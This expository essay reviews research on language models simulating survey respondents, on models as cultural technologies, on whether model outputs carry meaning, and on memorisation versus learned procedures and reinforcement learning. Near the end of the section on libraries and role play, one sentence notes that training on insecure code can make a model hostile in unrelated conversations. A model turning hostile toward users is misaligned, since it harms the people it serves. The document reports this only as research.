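| Simulation C | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | The young now trust the paper more than the old |
| Simulation D | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Every individual answer |

The average is 3 in every row. Simulation D also has the right spread and the right gap between the age groups. It might therefore be good enough to forecast an election, but it would be useless for predicting how Ana will react.

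A single score can hide these differences. One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Simulations A and B are both 1 point away from the real answers, although they fail in different ways. C and D both score a perfect 0, because the measure doesn't depend on who gave which answer.

### Early polls

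Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave a model backstories taken from surveys to simulate human samples. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to replicate four classic studies by varying only the simulated participants' surnames and titles, such as Mr or Ms. In the first three, larger models gave more faithful results, and the largest reproduced the original findings. The models' training data may have included descriptions of these studies, so the team altered the details of three of the four.

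The next year's results were less encouraging. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used American opinion polls to compare models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' opinions differed from the groups' even when the prompt asked for a particular group's view. The models reflected some groups' opinions badly, including those of people over 65 and widowed people.

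These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can reproduce the overall result of a classic experiment without accurately representing how widowed people differ from married ones.

### Too little variety and outsiders' stereotypes

*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) shows that models can get the average about right but not the spread, as in simulation A. It tested 34 models on a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none varied as much as people do. Pooling several models didn't close the gap.

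*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identity groups that included Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants wrote as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions after being told to speak from the perspective of one of these groups.

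One question asked what it is like to be a member of a particular group in American society. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of group members and those of outsiders imitating them, using six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The models' greater similarity to outsiders disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, but identity made little difference to anyone's answers on that task.

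Wang and colleagues attribute the stereotypes to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. The words "a blind person" are at least as likely to come from a sighted writer as from a blind one. White people rarely mention being White, so much of the text that does mention it may also come from others. In the hidden-source formula, an identity label is therefore evidence for a writer who uses that label, who may not belong to the group. Names are better evidence because they often appear next to an author's own words. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black men themselves had written.

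The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which they think favours the most likely answer over rarer ones. This explanation is doubtful, because a model minimises a logarithmic loss by matching the frequency of each answer, including the rare ones. A more plausible cause is that all four models had some further training as assistants.

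Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't help much. At 1.4, its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's, but it was already writing gibberish. A high temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including tokens that no person would write at that point.

### An artificial hivemind

Different models also give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. The main results cover 25 models, with answers sampled at a temperature of 1 from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

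They measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

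These scores sound high next to the figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, which Jiang and colleagues describe as only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding comparison, between answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Such pairs already have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

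In one of Jiang's tests, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs of answers with different ideas. Much of the measured similarity, but not all, therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and style.

Metaphors for time were also Jiang's best-known example. The team reported that the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% mentioned a river. In answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, and the answers were, if anything, more concentrated on one idea than it implied.

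Neither team knows how often people would describe time as a river, a common metaphor since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without reliable human answers for comparison, the models' frequent use of the river could be a fault or a fair reflection of what people write.

### What post-training removes

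A model could match a population badly for three reasons. The people who wrote its training text may not resemble the population, post-training may have removed some of the variety in its answers, or the prompt may describe the respondents badly. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it helps to separate these causes, since both learned from the same web text.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, written out as transcripts. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string of letters is an English word and another if it isn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane".

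The researchers scored each model by how much probability it assigned to what people did, using the same logarithmic penalty as in training. A model that assigns too much probability to the right answer therefore scores badly when people make mistakes.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report an average gap of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both are small, since by convention even 0.2 counts as a small effect. But the gap has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The reasoning result makes sense, because training for correct answers removes the mistakes that people make.

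Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the gap. The team found that a model's top choice matched people's responses less often after post-training. Sharpening the model's predictions would not have changed its top choice, so post-training must also change which answer the model considers most likely.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on conversations. They describe a base model as a mixture over speakers with different moods, beliefs and goals, which is essentially the hidden-source formula applied to dialogue.

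In one study, researchers removed a human turn from each of thousands of real conversations and had models write a replacement. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of human ones. A score of 1 means the two are statistically indistinguishable. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and on two collections of chats with AI models. Their post-trained versions scored substantially lower and wrote less varied replies.

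In one example, people and models played users planning a trip, each with a list of private preferences. When the other speaker asked "how are you doing today?", the person and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained assistant said it was good and immediately requested outdoor seating at places that were careful about COVID. On average, post-trained models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

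Kang and colleagues instructed only the assistants to simulate the user, so some of the difference between the two kinds of model may come from the prompt. This is less of a worry for Binz's result, which held across several prompt formats. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* also reports that post-training moves a model's writing away from human text. Its 2026 comparison used continuations of the same openings, written by the model before and after post-training.

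Base models sometimes wander off topic or lose track of what the speaker wants. Their knowledge also makes it hard for them to imitate, for example, a student who hasn't learned long division. Kang and colleagues suggest having a base model write several replies and an assistant model choose one without changing it. This combination scored about as well on MAUVE as the base models alone.

### What the description adds

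Changing the prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model, so researchers often start there. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the model for metaphors "from a poet known for startling imagery" or told it to avoid what most models would write. Among answers with a recognisable main idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers had no recognisable main idea.

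Describing the respondent helped even less in predicting individuals. Binz and colleagues added interview-style details about each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, which is practically nothing. But the transcripts also contain the participant's earlier responses, which may reveal more than age does, so the result is weaker evidence about surveys that give the model only a short description.

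A description that lists only a few traits also leaves most of a person unspecified. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same description can produce people with incompatible opinions, and that this is not an error. To keep talking to the same simulated person, the researcher has to add any new details from the model's answers to the prompt.

Even a detailed persona may affect the wording of a simulated person's posts less than the underlying model does. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network in which five models took turns playing 43 personas. Each persona came with a short biography and up to five sample posts. A classifier given only the wording of a new post identified the persona 32.6% of the time (chance was 2.3%) and the model 92% of the time.

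Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because picking one of five models is easier than picking one of 43 personas, and 32.6% is 14 times the chance rate. Another of Roytburg and Ippolito's tests is fairer. They averaged the posts for each combination of model and persona, then looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases it was the same model playing somebody else. The personas do change what the models write, but a simulated crowd built on one model will sound more like that model than like different people. (The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so the study doesn't test how well models imitate particular humans.)

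### Interviews and records of behaviour

Defenders of simulated respondents can reply that a few demographic labels describe a person poorly. Interviews, long life stories and records of past behaviour contain much more information.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested simulations based on records of how people played economic games. In one type of game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared account that benefits the whole group. A language model read the records of 3,691 players and scored their traits from 0 to 10, giving evidence for each score. Another model then used these profiles to simulate games with new rules, and the researchers compared the results with 250 games played by new people.

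The best profiles matched the human results better than no profile or a general-purpose persona did, in this type of game and two others. A single well-chosen trait worked about as well as a complete profile. But profiles from one type of game sometimes gave worse predictions for another type than no profile did. The players were new each time, so the study shows a better match to a population, not to individuals. Na and colleagues therefore support a limited version of the defence, in which the description must contain information relevant to the decision.

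Researchers can also train a model on behavioural records. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained further on people's responses in an earlier, smaller version of their dataset. On experiments that were not part of that training, its predictions improved by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), about twice the average decline from ordinary post-training. Whether further training makes a model more or less human-like therefore depends on what the training rewards.

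Rewarding a model for consistency can produce a convincing but inaccurate respondent. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated patient with depression who can become cheerful after a single exchange. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for staying in character, which cut inconsistency by more than 55%. This is useful, but real patients also contradict themselves, so a perfectly consistent simulation may not represent them any better.

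### Which kind of crowd

Of the three meanings of "crowd", a mixture fits base models best. In the conversations that Kang and colleagues tested, base models' replies cover much the same range as people's, and each reply reads like one speaker's. But the mixture is not a representative sample of a population, because people who post every day contribute far more text than people who never write online. Developers change the proportions again when they filter pages and repeat the best ones. Kang and colleagues do not determine which groups this over-represents. A base model that imitates Reddit users very well could still poorly predict how a country will vote.

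An average doesn't describe the individual answers of either kind of model. A simulated poll may match a population's average, as many models did in the word-listing task, but that average is a property of the whole set of answers. A model that keeps comparing time to a river is repeating one metaphor rather than blending it with others, such as time as a thief.

An assistant's output is closest to a majority answer, because one reply tends to dominate even at a temperature of 1, but that reply may not be the one most people would give. Binz's results suggest that post-training changes which answer is most likely, so polling an assistant partly measures the choices of the company that trained it.

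## Libraries, cultural technologies and the question of who is speaking

Researchers who poll a language model treat it as a stand-in for a population. Others compare models to the institutions people use to pool what they know, such as libraries, markets and government offices. In this version of the crowd framing, a chatbot's user is dealing with many other people through a machine, which makes it hard to say who, if anyone, is speaking when the chatbot answers.

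### Prices, statistics and cover letters

When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises and people buy less of it, though few have heard about the frost. The price condenses what growers, shippers and traders know into one number. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that language models, like prices, election results and economic statistics, are lossy summaries of what many people know or want.

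They borrow Chiang's JPEG comparison, but their account suggests an answer to his question of what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. A summary lets people do things they couldn't do with the full detail. For example, a user can have a model put a simple argument into flowery metaphors or condense ornate prose into plain language.

Summaries can also do damage by leaving things out. In their account of the 2008 financial crisis, central banks managed the economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. A language model learns to predict well on average, so they expect it to be least accurate in situations that were rare in its training text. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* adds that a model may give no sign that it is in such a situation.

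In the 2025 article's example, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Users of models trained on other models' answers, such as Olmo 3, also depend, even less directly, on the people who contributed to those other models.

The comparison with prices is limited because a price can change with every trade, while the largest language models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals.

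### Imitation and innovation

Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the article, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between minds. To be shared, ideas must take an outward form, such as speech or a diagram. Writing and printing changed that step, and he thinks language models do too. He calls them a new form of information retrieval rather than minds.

The contrast with minds comes from the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, who distinguish imitation from innovation. Suppose a new toy lights up only when someone puts certain blocks on it. A child can try the blocks one by one, while a model trained on text can pass on what people have written about similar toys but can't try the blocks. According to Farrell's summary in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, children do better than models at discovering new causal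 relationships. In their paper's title, the psychologists describe this as something models cannot do "(yet)".

The argument is strongest for base models. Reinforcement learning on code gives a model feedback on whether its programs work. This kind of trial and error is limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, but it means that some models learn from more than imitation.

Farrell divides the view of models as cultural technologies into four perspectives, and says he is closest to the one he calls Gopnikism.

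| Perspective | What culture is | What matters about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Gopnikism | Useful knowledge that people gained by exploring the world | It passes this knowledge on, sometimes with distortions |
| Interactionism | Ideas that last because they suit human minds and societies | People react to its text as if an agent had written it |
| Structuralism | A system, such as language, that works independently of speakers' intentions | It produces culture without intending anything |
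| Role play | A stock of characters, situations and clichés | It can play many of these characters, and the conversation narrows them down |

Proponents of these perspectives disagree about whether it matters that a model learns from text alone. Gopnikists consider it a serious limitation. Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby think language never depended on direct contact with the world. Interactionists are more concerned with readers, who may be good at spotting deliberate lies but poor at spotting a model's wrong guesses, which can sound more plausible than the truth.

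Farrell's later essay, *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, compares models to an oral tradition. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia who claimed to repeat long songs without error but rebuilt each one from stock phrases and scenes. Lord concluded that there was no original for the versions to vary from. This comparison suits cover letters better than the JPEG analogy does, because there is no original cover letter to blur. Farrell likens a model to the tradition, not to a singer, who performs for people he can see and changes the song if they grow restless. A chatbot also adjusts when a user complains, so the difference must lie in the human relationship between singer and audience rather than in the adjustment.

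### How a new sentence could inherit its meaning

If a model is a kind of library, its output should have meaning for the same reason that a library's books do, which is that their authors meant something. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. It has the following steps:

1. Language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses.
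2. They have no beliefs, desires or intentions.
3. Only something that has beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words whose meaning isn't inherited.
4. So if a model's output means anything, it inherits that meaning from text that people wrote.

It is easy to see how copies inherit what their words refer to. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of the book. It would still refer to him if a broken photocopier copied a page by accident. But language models also write sentences that aren't copies of anything.

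Lederman and Mahowald first consider n-gram models, which choose each word by looking only at the previous n − 1 words in their training text. If n is 1,000, the model copies long passages, like a photocopier. If n is 1, it picks single words at random. Each word still inherits its meaning, but a string of them is nearly always gibberish. Even if the model happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would count the sentence as meaningless, like words formed by wind blowing sand.

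An n-gram model with n set to 2 might write "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". The first and last words are connected only through the verb between them. Lederman and Mahowald therefore doubt that longer sentences from such a model mean anything as a whole.

A program could replace each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, but it means something, even if nobody has written it before. Its words get their meanings from earlier uses, and its structure comes from the original sentence. To mean something, a new sentence therefore needs both meaningful words and something that combines them.

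Grammar isn't enough to do the binding, because a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest intelligibility, which means that someone could use the conventions of the language to understand the sentence. They argue that a language model gets this from its training text, since a model trained on intelligible text mostly writes intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would write gibberish. They conclude that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning too.

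### A name that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald then give a counterexample to the view they have defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there used it for him. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, so that even the things it names are new.

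Human intentions might still supply the reference in other ways, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** Models without this training could probably perform the task too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought about. But if two teams built the same model, one to chat and the other to calculate the probabilities of sentences, it would be odd if only the first team's model wrote meaningful text.
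- **The user.** A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They consider this the best option, but a reader can find meaning in almost anything. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

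The problem disappears if the model has intentions of its own, because on a standard theory a person introduces a name by intending to use it for someone. The authors defend this possibility with interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation is easy to use and predicts behaviour accurately across many situations. We can predict that a friend who wants coffee will go and buy some, without knowing any brain chemistry. Similarly, if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the easiest way to predict its other statements about Lu is to say that it believes this.

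Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, and many philosophers would also grant beliefs to fish. But accepting the solution means giving up step 2 of bibliotechnism and seeing the model as more like a librarian than a library.

The game of twenty questions suggests a difficulty for this solution. A model can answer consistently in the game without having chosen an object, and GPT-4 may likewise not have chosen Robespierre when it wrote "Marion Starlight". The first detail, a birth in the 18th century, fits millions of people. If someone regenerated the text from just after the name and got a description of Danton, it would be hard to maintain that the name had stood for Robespierre all along. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the more modest response of keeping bibliotechnism and denying that such new names refer to anyone.

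### Whether the sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that these outputs have even inherited meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

In their main example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. The object is actually a baseball bat. Everyone else assumes she meant the baseball bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any sounds or marks could have countless meanings, and a speaker has to connect them to the conventions of a particular language.

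They explain the apparent meaning of chatbots' answers as a useful pretence. If a user asks which mammals can fly and the model mentions a "bat", the user takes the word to mean the animal because only that meaning would be relevant. The user can learn something true this way, although on their view the word had no meaning in the model's output.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

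- Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
- A sentence is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the claim that chatbots' sentences are meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever say that chatbots do have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires such intentions.

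They point out that people often say things they don't intend. A doctor means to remind his child about a school test but accidentally texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the message. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", but "bat" still means bat. These cases show that meaning can differ from what a speaker has in mind, but not that there can be meaning without any intention, since both speakers were trying to tell somebody something.

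Stone and Stojnić therefore also need to explain what determines which word a speaker used. They say it depends on the entry in the speaker's mental dictionary that produced it and on the history connecting that entry to the word's origin. "Racket" for sports equipment goes back to Arabic, while "racket" for a noise began as an English imitation of the sound. The account also fits Sita's case, because she presumably drew on her entry for the animal.

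Whether a model has anything like these entries is partly an empirical question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever meaning is relevant. This is true when the token enters the network, but Stone and Stojnić explain that transformers then compute a representation that varies with the surrounding words. A model can therefore use nearby words such as "tennis" and "serve" to distinguish "racket" the sports equipment from "racket" the noise.

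Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument against inherited meaning. Suppose another community's language had the same grammar as English and its texts had the same statistics, but its words had entirely different meanings. A model trained on those texts would learn the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistics, not intelligibility. But a photocopier would print the same marks in both communities, and they accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original. The argument alone therefore can't rule out inherited meaning.

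### Who is speaking

A sentence can be meaningful without being anyone's statement. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether Claude itself means anything when it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". A bank's form letter is easier to attribute because people at the bank designed it to convey specific information, whereas no developer decides in the same way what a chatbot will say to a particular user.

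In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. One set of weights can serve thousands of people at once, so on this view they are talking to thousands of different entities. Chalmers draws a parallel with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who have separate memories for work and home, presumably because one body, like one set of weights, can support more than one stream of memory.

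Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these exchanges and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether the entity has any experience, but it matters less for deciding which entity a user's next message will reach.

Chalmers's answer doesn't mention the people who wrote the training text, who are central to the institutional view. Farrell and colleagues expect conflict between people who produce information and companies that distribute it. The two groups need each other, but each profits when the other charges less. This conflict was already causing difficulty for local newspapers and academic journals before language models. Because a few companies own models that draw on so much writing, those companies may be able to keep most of the benefit. Farrell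 and colleagues note that earlier technologies led to institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, but only after people worked to create them.

However, the comparison with libraries and markets doesn't explain why a chatbot usually keeps to one character throughout a conversation. A library can hold books that contradict each other, and a price has no personality. Farrell and colleagues also compare chatbots to fictional characters such as Peter Rabbit, whom people invent to pass on information, but this comparison doesn't explain what keeps the character consistent. Farrell uses role play to explain that. He recalls AI Dungeon, an early adventure game built on GPT-2 that kept losing track of its story, and says that much of the later training and many hidden instructions serve to keep a model in one role. Someone who thought of a model only as a library or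 a market also wouldn't expect training on insecure code to make it hostile in unrelated conversations.

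## Answers that no writer had written

Language models can correctly answer many questions whose answers appear nowhere in their training text. Some of this ability comes from learning to predict text, because a general method can be the most efficient way to predict many different texts. The rest comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a checker scores the results.

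### A table of sums or a way of adding

A program can add two numbers by looking up the answer in a table or by working it out. With small numbers, you can't tell from the answers alone which it does. A table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, which a language model could easily store. With five-digit numbers, the table has 8.1 billion entries of about 17 bits each, or 138 billion bits, which is nearly five times the estimated capacity of a model with 8 billion weights. If such a model reliably adds five-digit numbers, it must have learned some procedure for doing so, as Chiang thought would happen with strong enough compression.

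A model may use a procedure for one part of a task and stored answers for another. The addition method children learn at school does the same, combining a memorized table of the hundred sums of two single digits with a rule for carrying.

We can't infer from the training objective which of these a network has learned. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares calling a model a pattern matcher to describing a river as gravity acting on water. That description is true but doesn't explain the river's course. A model's written working isn't conclusive evidence either. Kelly cites research in which networks sometimes represented an answer internally before writing the steps that supposedly led to it.

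A better test is to change the problem in a way that makes no difference to someone who knows the method. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, and the classic shift is three. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy usually fell between the first and third letters of its answer. Accuracy held steady only when the shift was three and the text consisted of English words, which suggests that the model had memorised what many words look like under that cipher.

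Remembered facts can also interfere with a procedure that a model can otherwise carry out. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) replaced true values in a database with false ones and asked the same questions, which still required the same steps. On the hardest questions, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights scored 66.2% on the true data and 55.4% on the altered data. A version with 2 billion weights scored 43.2% and 35.1%. The larger model scored higher on both, but altering the data lowered its score by at least as much.

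### The documents behind an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 easy mathematical ones. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

The direct way to measure influence is to remove a document, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this millions of times, so the team estimated the result with influence functions:

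influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x).

Here L(x) is the model's loss on the document, f is the log-probability of the answer, ∇ is how a quantity changes as each weight changes, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. The formula estimates how giving the document a little more importance in training would move the weights, and how that movement would change the answer's log-probability. In a test on a smaller fine-tuning dataset, retraining without the documents the method ranked highest hurt accuracy more than retraining without random ones.

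For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. For mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents.

The influential documents for mathematics mostly showed how to solve a similar problem. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, they included a JavaScript function that calculates the slope and a multiple-choice exercise on the formula. Documents like these were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which was rarely true of documents that helped with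 factual questions.

A learned procedure should produce this pattern. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums, and their argument is reasonable because the documents they did find were so relevant. They also chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about harder reasoning. A more recent experiment fits their account. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training a model on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text made later training on language, code and mathematics more effective.

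### Common tasks and likely answers

A model can have a general method and still apply it better to familiar material. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter, such as decoding a cipher.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when they were the most probable kind of text and 47% when they were the least probable, although the decoding steps are the same in both cases.

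Bayes' rule may explain this. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right word over another by 4 to 1, but the other word is ten times as common in that position. The combined odds then favour the wrong word by 2.5 to 1. Taking word frequency into account is sensible when guessing a smudged word in a letter, but harmful when decoding a cipher whose message is meant to be unusual.

The frequency of the task also mattered, though training for reasoning had reduced its effect. Earlier models were much worse at making an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first. The reasoning model scored 99.9% and 100% on the two versions, but it used far more tokens on the rarer, second-letter one. On a harder task, sorting words that all begin with "i", it did noticeably better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

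Larger models need fewer examples to learn a task. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted artificial tasks into training text at set frequencies and found that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones didn't. So a model's failure on a rare task may reflect its size more than a limit of language models in general.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt. The table gives the best score any model achieved with any of five prompting methods.

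| Language | Public GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

A person who can program in Python would also struggle with these languages, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Whitespace programs, for example, consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Rarity can't fully explain the models' poor results, since they did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer projects than Brainfuck. Still, a model with a fully general ability to turn algorithms into code should have solved more than a tenth of the problems when given the manual.

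### Learning from a checker

Next-token training makes existing text more probable. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't need any text to copy. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem and two of them reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.125. In the simplest version, training then changes the weights in proportion to

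Σ (score − average score) × ∇ log p(solution),

where p(solution) is the probability the model gave to that solution and the sum covers all 16. The two correct solutions get a factor of 0.875 and the others a factor of −0.125. The correct ones therefore become more probable, whether or not a person would ever have written them.

The argument for the simulator framing assumes that training rewards a model for matching existing text, so it does not apply when a checker scores only the final answer. Such a checker gives the same score to a textbook proof and to a page of private shorthand that no mathematician would recognise, provided both reach the same answer.

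But the model has to find a correct solution before it can learn from one. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and it learns nothing from the rest. Some researchers therefore suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

### New abilities or better access to old ones

To test this suspicion, researchers measure how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, which they call pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

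pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the easier one.

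*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this kind of reversal in several families of models, on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. By this account, reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of reasoning. Of the two methods, only distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, added new kinds of reasoning.

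With a large k, however, a model can score well by guessing. If the answer to a question is a single number and a model has a 1% chance of guessing it, 256 attempts will include the right number 92% of the time. Programs that have to pass a set of tests are harder to get right by luck, so this objection applies less to the coding results.

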